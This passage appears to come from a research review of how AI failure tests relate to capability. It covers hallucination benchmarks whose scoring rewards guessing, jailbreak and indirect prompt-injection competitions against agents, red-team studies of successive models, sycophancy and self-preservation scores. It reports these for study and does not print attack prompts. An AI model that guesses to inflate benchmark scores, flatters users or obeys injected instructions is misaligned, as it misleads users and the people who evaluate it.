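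Lin and colleagues gave separate results for the 380 TruthfulQA questions they hadn't tried on GPT-3, which allow an estimate of the effect's size. On all 817 questions, the largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.209 out of 1, behind the 0.261 of GPT-J, the largest open model of the GPT-Neo/J family. On the 380 questions, the scores were 0.284 and 0.287, so nearly the whole gap came from the selection. The largest GPT-3 also scored higher than the next size down, which had beaten it on the full test. The smallest GPT-3 still scored highest in its family, at 0.378, and the open models still got worse with size. The 2021 finding therefore holds up fairly well, except that the largest GPT-3 came last because of how the questions were selected.

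On SimpleQA, unlike TruthfulQA, larger models did better from the start. GPT-4o got more than four times as many questions right as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Wei and colleagues meant the test to show whether models "know what they know", which depends on how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. But reporting only the share of right answers treats it as a test of general knowledge.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe the test as a measure of the knowledge stored in a model. They cut it to 1,000 questions after finding wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and too many questions on some topics. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines right answers with willingness to abstain. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was getting 70.2% of the questions right, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*,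 a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

### Guessing and abstention

A model can answer more questions correctly and also hallucinate more if it says "I don't know" less often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks discourage admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, even though every wrong guess is a hallucination.

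OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about this argument, gives an example from SimpleQA with two of the company's small models.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, o4-mini averages 0.24 − 0.75c and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages 0.22 − 0.26c. The newer model scores higher as long as c is more than about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept about 25 more wrong answers in return for one more right one.

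The original SimpleQA results show the same thing across eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rankings by most right answers and by fewest wrong answers have a correlation of about -0.36. Two of the weakest models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, got about 5% of the questions right but had the fewest wrong answers, because they declined to answer three quarters of the time. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship in general, but the results show that which model is best on SimpleQA can depend on whether right or wrong answers are counted.

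SimpleQA Verified grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and combines the grades into a single score, F1. The formula is F1 = 2C / (1 + C + I), where C is the share of all questions answered correctly and I is the share answered incorrectly. On the original questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a higher F1 than o4-mini (about 0.30 against 0.24), although o4-mini is more accurate. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer model, says that this rule penalizes abstention, but not severely.

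F1 still rewards some fairly poor guesses. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the count of attempts and, if the chance of being right is p, an average of p to the count of right answers. This raises F1 on average whenever p is greater than F1/2. A model with an F1 of 0.556, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, can therefore expect to raise its score with any guess that has more than about a 28% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues recognised that F1 encourages guessing and suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of 9 points, a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% sure. But the right penalty depends on the user, since a wrong date does far more harm in a legal filing than in a pub quiz.

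Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and unsure answers separately avoids having to choose how to weigh them against each other. On a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos Preview said it was unsure 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1%. A hospital and a games company can each use these figures to decide whether the model suits them.

Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing, and they would rather change how those benchmarks are scored. If they are right, optimising a model for general benchmarks will push it towards more hallucination, even as its knowledge improves. Other training can counteract this, as it seems to have done with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

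### Hallucinations on production-like prompts

The best comparison between a hallucination test and ordinary use comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the safety and behaviour of its new models. OpenAI ran two new models and their predecessors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI also ran all four models on SimpleQA. The card reports how much the share of replies with at least one major error fell, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* quotes the underlying percentages.

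| | Wrong answers on SimpleQA, without web access | Production-like replies with a major error, with web access |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.8% |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 46% | 22% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 52% | 20.6% |

On both measures, gpt-5-thinking has the lowest error rate and each new model improves on the one it replaced. But o3 has the second-lowest error rate on SimpleQA and the highest on production-like prompts, and the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.4. With only four models, o3's change in rank is enough to lower the correlation that far.

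SimpleQA was also a poor guide to the size of the improvements. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 13%, while production-like replies with a major error fell by 78%. The SimpleQA rate was about twice the production-like rate for o3 but about eight times for gpt-5-thinking, so a developer who used o3's ratio to predict gpt-5-thinking's production-like error rate would have badly overestimated it.

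Web access is one reason for the difference, since a model that can search relies less on memory, but it can't explain all of it. OpenAI also tested models on two public sets of prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies of notable people. Even with web access turned off, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these prompts.

The obscurity of SimpleQA's questions probably matters more. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts like birthdays should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. People writing questions to defeat GPT-4 end up with many such facts, while users more often ask about things that many people have written about. Better reasoning or more careful writing may remove errors on familiar subjects without helping a model recall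 who won an obscure award.

A model's accuracy can also depend on the length of its answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that give correct short answers also write accurate long ones. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of a longer request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong when writing about his life. They also found that one error in an answer tended to be followed by another, which a test with one fact per question can't detect.

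For the production-like figures, OpenAI's judge agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge had tended to be right. The rates also change between reports. The original system card reported major errors in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies. In figures that AIgazine took from the GPT-5.2 system card, the rate was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A difference in the prompts, the judge or the model version could explain the change for GPT-5 Thinking, so it is safer to compare models within one report than across several.

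In 2026 OpenAI also began to report errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing a mistake. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations.

Flagged conversations come from real users, but the selection effect applies to them too, because they are questions that an earlier model got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that they aren't representative of its traffic. On these conversations, the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. If many of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5's own, some of the drop in repeated errors would have appeared even if the new model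 were no better. The slight drop in overall errors is more informative about general accuracy, but it may not carry over to ordinary use, since OpenAI's forecast from replayed ordinary conversations implied a rise in fabricated facts, though from a very low rate.

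## How failure tests correlate with capability across models

OpenAI's GPT-5 figures cover only four models, all from one company. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared 26 open chat models on dozens of safety tests. Those models are all obsolete now, so the results are historical, but few studies have tested the same models for as many kinds of failure.

### The capability score

Ren and colleagues measured general ability with 12 benchmarks, including school maths, medical exam questions and everyday physical reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score.

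1. They put the results in a table, the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They looked for 12 weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1 and which make the weighted sums of the models' results as spread out as possible. This set of weights is the first principal component.
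4. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. In symbols, sᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is the weight.

The capability scores ranged from -7.56 for Alibaba's smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mistral's largest Mixtral model. They accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table, or about 8.5 out of a total of 12, since each of the 12 rescaled columns has a variance of 1.

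The first principal component accounts for 70.8% of the variance, which is about what one would expect from 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the component would account for (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance, which is 70.2% when b is 12 and r is 0.675. So the 70.8% mostly reflects that models which do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others. It doesn't mean that the component captures 70.8% of what makes a model good, because all 12 benchmarks have known answers and none measures whether a reply is clear or useful to the person who asked.

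Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to behave better on the test.

### Tests that rose and fell with capability

The table includes three sets of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. It also includes two measures of how much people like a model's replies.

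| Test | A good result means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Right answers to questions written to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Right answers despite typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with changes that fooled newer models | 0.458 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | No harmful content | -0.314 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model | No harmful content | -0.428 |
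| Jailbreaks using a searched-for string of characters | No harmful content | -0.284 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | -0.668 |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation, as scored by a model | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Replies that visitors prefer | 0.621 |

More capable models did better on the older adversarial tests and got higher preference scores, but they did no better, and possibly worse, against jailbreaks. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had this fault.

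These figures link the failure tests to people's preferences only through the capability score, but they limit what the direct correlations could have been. If two tests have correlations a and b with the capability score, and all three measures cover the same models, the correlation between the two tests must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. The correlation with MT-Bench must therefore be at least 0.28 for ANLI, and between -0.89 and 0.22 for the jailbreaks written by a model. So ANLI scores were at least weakly correlated with how well these models held conversations, while the jailbreak results had at most a weak positive correlation and may have had a negative one.

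A test's subject doesn't predict how its scores will correlate with capability. On HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise hallucinations, the correlation was 0.89 for dialogue but only 0.18 for question answering. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.81 for the multiple-choice version but 0.33 for the truth of written answers. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it was 0.77 when the passage contained the answer and -0.37 when it did not. Ren and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes a safety test should measure its correlation with capability, because plausible arguments about what a test measures are often wrong.

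### Fixed tests and active attackers

ANLI consists of questions about whether one statement follows from another. People wrote them to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which were among the best language models of 2018 and 2019. Later models get the same questions, so those that read better answer more of them correctly, and the test gradually becomes a measure of reading ability.

AdvGLUE takes questions from an ordinary benchmark, GLUE, and rewords them in ways that fooled two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. Scores on the original questions had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, and scores on the reworded ones 0.655, so the rewording made almost no difference for ranking the 2024 models. The correlation was lower for AdvGLUE++, which used attacks on newer models to reword the questions.

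An active attacker can choose different inputs for each model. Suppose a weak model fails on 10% of varied prompts and a strong one on 1%. On a fixed set of such prompts, the strong model would fail a tenth as often. But an attacker who tries 500 different prompts and needs only one to work has a 99.3% chance of succeeding against the strong model (1 − 0.99^500) and almost a 100% chance against the weak one. The tenfold difference in failure rates barely changes the attacker's chance of success. The attacker can also look for weaknesses that only the strong model has, such as those that come from following complicated instructions.

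Ren and colleagues attribute part of the contrast in their results to this difference between static and dynamic tests. But that difference can't explain the jailbreak results, because their three sets of jailbreaks were also static. They took the attacks from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks, and didn't adapt them to the 26 models.

A better explanation is that a model too weak to follow a passage will fail ANLI, but a model too weak to write working instructions for a crime will pass a jailbreak test, just like a model that refuses. The results for 27 base models support this. These models weren't trained as assistants, so they were unlikely to refuse, and their correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance were much more negative than those for chat models, from -0.615 to -0.792. On plain harmful requests with no attack, the correlation was -0.655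 for base models and -0.182 for chat models. The trend in base models therefore probably came largely from a growing ability to produce harmful content, which refusal training offset in the chat models.

The study's clearest example of an attack that adapts to each model comes from image recognition. Results on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of photographs that earlier image classifiers got wrong, had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary accuracy. The correlation was -0.418 when an algorithm calculated tiny pixel changes to fool each particular classifier. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because the classifiers facing the pixel attack had been specially trained to resist such attacks. That training often lowers ordinary accuracy, which could produce a negative correlation by itself.

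RuLES, a test of whether models obey rules such as keeping a password secret, comes closer to holding the task constant. The correlation between its scores and capability was 0.416 for straightforward cases, 0.235 when the user sent unrelated harmless messages and 0.161 when the user tried to trick the model. We would expect this order if attacks weaken the link with capability, but most of the drop came between the first two cases, neither of which involved an attack. With 26 models, the order could also easily have been different.

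Sycophancy also got worse with capability in base models (-0.656), so training on human approval can't be the only cause. More capable models may be better at predicting which answer the user would like.

The scoring rule alone can also make a test for a fault measure ability instead. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while the root mean square (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201 on the same benchmark. The Brier score is the average of (a − c)² + a(1 − a), where c is the model's confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Lower scores are better. Only the first term measures calibration, while the second mostly reflects accuracy.

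For example, a model that is right 90% of the time but always expresses 70% confidence scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The Brier score ranks the badly calibrated model first because it is right more often. A developer could improve this score without improving the model's calibration.

### What 26 models can show

If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for ANLI and -0.6 to 0.1 for the jailbreaks using character strings. The interval for the jailbreaks written by a model would barely exclude zero. The difference between ANLI and the jailbreaks is therefore well supported, but the finding that more capable chat models were easier to jailbreak is much less certain. When Ren and colleagues used training compute instead of the capability score,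 the three jailbreak correlations were between -0.09 and -0.23.

The models weren't independent, either. All 26 came from only eight companies or institutes, and eight of the models were Qwen1.5 in different sizes. A company that trains one of its models to refuse will usually train the others to refuse too, so for questions about refusal, the effective number of models is probably closer to eight than to 26. A single developer that released very capable models with little refusal training could be enough to make the overall correlation negative.

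The models also differed enormously in ability. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such models are much easier to rank correctly than three leading models released in the same month. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models because their methods needed probabilities that companies don't reveal. When they scored GPT-4o separately, it was well above all the open models. So ANLI's high correlation doesn't show that it could have ranked the best models of 2024, let alone those of 2026.

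### Public attack competitions on AI agents

More recent evidence comes from attacks on AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records, without knowing which model they were attacking.

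More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. The models therefore couldn't be ranked by whether they can fail, but attack success rates still differed between them. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the conversation itself.

The organisers then took successful attacks on one model and tried them on others. They compared each model's average failure rate on these attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but the organisers found little consistent relationship between capability and robustness. They noted that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness, and that GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Release date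 and extra reasoning time didn't make a consistent difference either.

Despite a few exceptions, the results fit a weak tendency for more capable models to be more robust. Such a tendency would be of little use for choosing between two particular models. If it is real, it is the opposite of the one Ren and colleagues found in 2024 for chat models and jailbreaks. This may be because by 2025 the leading companies were training their best models to resist such attacks.

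The success rates from the live competition also have problems. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had learned which attacks worked, so its rate may be too high. Some participants found loopholes in the judging. For example, when an agent had been told not to use French, one participant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times.

A second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results with newer models. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. This time all the attacks were hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

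Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest and highest rates. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, with Gemini 2.5 Pro both highly capable and the most vulnerable. The models didn't all run under the same conditions, since ten of the 13 had extended reasoning turned off while Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant so that people wouldn't all attack the first one on the list, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

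Neither competition measures how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. In the 2026 competition, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attempt. They plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios, because fixed collections of attacks soon go out of date.

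### Successive versions of one model

Comparing models from different companies mixes differences in capability with differences in safety training. Comparing several generations of one company's models avoids some of this problem and is closer to a developer's usual task of deciding whether a new version is better than the last. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models.

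Mitra used a program that repeatedly altered and combined attacks. For each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm, it kept the attack that a judge model scored highest. The attack success rate was the share of attacks kept after 200 rounds that produced harmful content. Mitra ran the program three times against each model and also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
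|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Attack success rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks that the model didn't refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Success rate of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attack success rate for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Attack success rate for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

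The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported the third row as the attack success rate. Mitra corrected this in November, because many of the replies that weren't refusals were harmless. The correction cut the rates by half to two thirds but left the four models in the same order.

Each Gemma generation was larger than the last and almost certainly more capable, although Mitra didn't measure capability. Attack success barely changed from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, rose with Gemma 3 and fell with Gemma 4. So neither a new Gemma's capability nor its resistance to attack would have predicted the other. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but can't rule out other training changes or the possibility that a more capable model gives the attacker more to exploit.

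The evidence for the rise is only suggestive. All three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. Another weakness is the judge, because a larger model that checked 46 replies the judge had labeled harmful gave only 34 of them the same label.

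The overall rate also hides large differences between types of harm. Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate and almost never helped with cybercrime. But attacks seeking misinformation succeeded about three times as often against it as against Gemma 2, so a company worried about misinformation might have been better off with the older model.

Mitra's results also show that developers can greatly overestimate a new model's improvement if they test it only with attacks that worked on the previous version. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 produced harmful content from Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, but a new search for attacks against Gemma 4 reached 12.3%.

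Anthropic's models have shown a similar reversal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three models with two types of attack, which succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The most effective type of attack differed between models, so a different mix of attacks might have changed the order.

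### Harmful medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice. It counted harmful omissions as well as harmful recommendations, because a model can pass any jailbreak test by refusing, but a doctor who gets no advice may miss a serious illness. The test measures a specific failure on inputs close to real use, but it is not adversarial, because the cases were not selected for having made models fail.

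Doctors, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Wu and colleagues recorded which of these actions each of 31 models recommended and calculated three scores.

- Safety measures how well a model avoids harm. Each case starts at 1 and loses an amount that depends on the number and severity of the errors. A single severe error brings it to 0.
- Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended every important action.
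- Restraint is the share of its recommendations that were clearly appropriate, leaving out harmful ones and counting only appropriate and doubtful ones.

Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The rank correlations were similar, at 0.66 and 0.63. Safety did not correlate significantly with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but Restraint did. Completeness did not correlate significantly with any of the general or medical benchmarks.

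Wu and colleagues emphasise how much these benchmarks leave unexplained. GPQA-Diamond accounts for about 37% of the variance in Safety, and LMArena for about 41% (the squares of their correlations). This is a good reason not to choose a medical system by its general scores. Still, LMArena's correlation of 0.64 is fairly strong, given that LMArena measures people's preferences in general chat and Safety measures the safety of advice to doctors. Nearly all the models had come out within the previous year, and a wider range would probably have given a higher correlation.

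Omissions probably help explain why safety rose with general ability here. They made up 76.6% of severe errors, and avoiding them takes medical knowledge. A program that always recommended only reassurance would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the worst of the 31 models.

Too little restraint was harmful as well, and the safest models tended to show moderate restraint. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions to some models. GPT-5 was cautious by default, and its advice became safer when they encouraged it to recommend more. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice more dangerous, because it already recommended a lot.

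## Whether good behaviour is one trait or several

If all good behaviour came from one underlying trait, developers could learn a lot from a single failure. A model that flattered its testers would probably also be worse than average at telling the truth, refusing to help criminals and protecting users' privacy. If these behaviours are separate, developers can't infer anything about the others from the flattery. Psychologists have long argued over a similar question about human intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed their main tool for studying it, factor analysis.

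### How factor analysis looks for shared traits

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced them. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly its results depend on that factor. If a single factor explains everything that tests i and j have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ.

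Suppose researchers give many models four tests, which measure how well each model refuses requests about fraud, refuses requests about weapons, avoids flattery and avoids inventing facts. The table shows two sets of hypothetical results.

| Pair of tests | Correlation with one trait | Correlation with two traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and weapons | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fraud and flattery | 0.63 | 0.10 |
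| Fraud and invented facts | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Weapons and flattery | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Weapons and invented facts | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Flattery and invented facts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce all the one-trait correlations exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, so this factor accounts for (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36)/4, or 57.5%, of the total variance.

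A single factor cannot reproduce the two-trait correlations, whatever its four loadings are. With one factor, the fraud–weapons correlation times the flattery–facts correlation would equal the fraud–flattery correlation times the weapons–facts correlation, because both products equal the product of all four loadings. In the two-trait case, the first product is 0.30 and the second is 0.01. Two factors, one for refusing harmful requests and one for honesty, would fit well.

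Real correlations never fit exactly, so researchers need rules for how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random datasets with the same number of models and tests, and keep a factor only if it is larger than the matching factor in nearly all of them. They also use measures of fit, which compare the correlations implied by the factors with the actual ones. By convention, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) should be below 0.06 and the comparative fit index (CFI) above 0.95. Some researchers use principal components, like the one behind the capability score, instead of factors. Components summarise all the variance in the tests, while factors summarise only the variance the tests share, but the two methods often give similar answers.

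### Four studies with different answers

Four studies from 2026 applied these methods to models' behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden) found a general factor behind nearly all the behaviours tested. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues) found that refusals of different kinds of harmful request were close to one-dimensional. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues preferred three factors. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues chose not to infer any factors.

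| | Models | Tests | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24 models from nine companies | 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | One component with 60% of the variance |
| May | 61 configurations of 16 models from five companies | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | GPT-5.2 | First component 7.4 times as large as the second |
| July | 18 models from eight companies | Three benchmarks for AI agents | Labels, fixed rules or GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark | No component larger than chance could produce |
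| August | 134 models | Eight safety benchmarks | Language models for four benchmarks, simpler programs for the other four | 47% of the variance with one factor, 77% with three |

In the February study, Petrova and Burden put models under pressure over several turns. In one scenario, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money too, and then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. A good model keeps saying that the business isn't financially viable. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against criteria written for that scenario.

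About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first component accounted for as much variation as 22.3 average behaviours, far more than the 5.3 that random data could produce. The second accounted for only 2.9. With just 24 models, chance alone can produce a larger component than that, so Petrova and Burden could easily have missed a real second trait of moderate size.

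Even if good behaviour is a single trait, one failure is limited evidence about a model's other behaviours. At a correlation of 0.54, one behaviour accounts for 29% of the variance in another, and knowing one reduces the typical error in predicting the other by about 16%. An average over many behaviours would be a much better predictor.

Some behaviours were also more closely tied to the general factor than others. Resisting flattery had a loading of 0.89, but resisting prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, had only 0.49. Resistance to attacks, the behaviour that red teams test most directly, was therefore one of the poorer predictors of the other behaviours. It was also the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the best three.

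Self-preservation had the only negative loading, at -0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models. Petrova and Burden interpret it as evidence that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their judge gave high scores for accepting human control, so a negative loading would mean that better-behaved models are more inclined to preserve themselves.

In the August study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In this method, a model passes a question with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities.

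Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. However, the RMSEA never reached a good value, and one version of parallel analysis kept only two factors. They therefore treat only the existence of at least two factors as robust.

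### Which behaviours the studies chose

Zhang and colleagues' result is only about refusal. They collected ten replies to every prompt, and the judge marked each one safe or unsafe. Models that refused requests in one of 18 categories of harm usually refused requests in the others. This fits earlier research they cite showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal.

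The ratio between the first two components was only 3.3 on a second set of prompts, XSafety, barely above the usual threshold of 3. But Zhang and colleagues collected just one reply per XSafety prompt. In their simulation, a real common factor accounted for 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. The lower ratio is therefore only weak evidence for a second dimension.

The other studies also found that models which fail to refuse one kind of harmful request tend to fail to refuse others. In the August study, models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. In the July study, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a jailbreak test and scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

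Even if good behaviour is one trait, models can fail more often on some kinds of prompt than on others. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave safe replies to 86.5% of prompts about child abuse and 97.8% of attempts to obtain personal information. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 models and found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test. Deniz and colleagues conclude that resistance to one style of jailbreak offers almost no guarantee of resistance to another. But the gap could be just as large if some styles were harder for every model, and the models might then still rank in the same order on every style.

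The studies disagree mainly about whether refusing harmful requests correlates with other good behaviour. Petrova and Burden's loadings imply a correlation of nearly 0.6 between honesty and refusing harmful content, while the August study found a correlation of 0.01 between its refusal and truthfulness factors. However, that truthfulness factor rests on only two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the second is a set of harmful requests. The program that scored TruthfulQA was also inconsistent, typically giving repeated runs of the same model different marks on a quarter of the questions. The correlation between refusal and honesty in general may well be higher than 0.01.

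Studies can also give the same name to different behaviours. Petrova and Burden's two privacy behaviours had loadings of 0.93 and 0.81. But in Deniz and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between privacy and the other eight areas was only 0.13, ignoring the sign. Petrova and Burden tested whether models protect personal information in conversation, whereas half of Deniz and colleagues' privacy tests check whether a model reproduces personal details, such as email addresses, from existing texts. GPT-4o had the highest privacy score of any model in *aiXamine* but scored only 1.67 out of 5 for privacy protection in the February study.

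Wang and colleagues' three benchmarks had even less in common. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which probably improved Llama's score.

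Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with how often agents complete customer-service tasks for a shop, which is closer to a measure of ordinary quality. Scores on tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at these tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, none of the safety scores had a statistically significant correlation with task success, and the largest correlation was 0.23. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6.

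### How judges can create or hide a common factor

In the February study, one judge scored all 37 behaviours. If it was biased towards a particular writing style, the models with that style would have got higher scores on every behaviour. Suppose that two behaviours are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the bias adds the same amount to both of a model's scores, and that amount has a variance of 0.5 across models, the correlation between the scores would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

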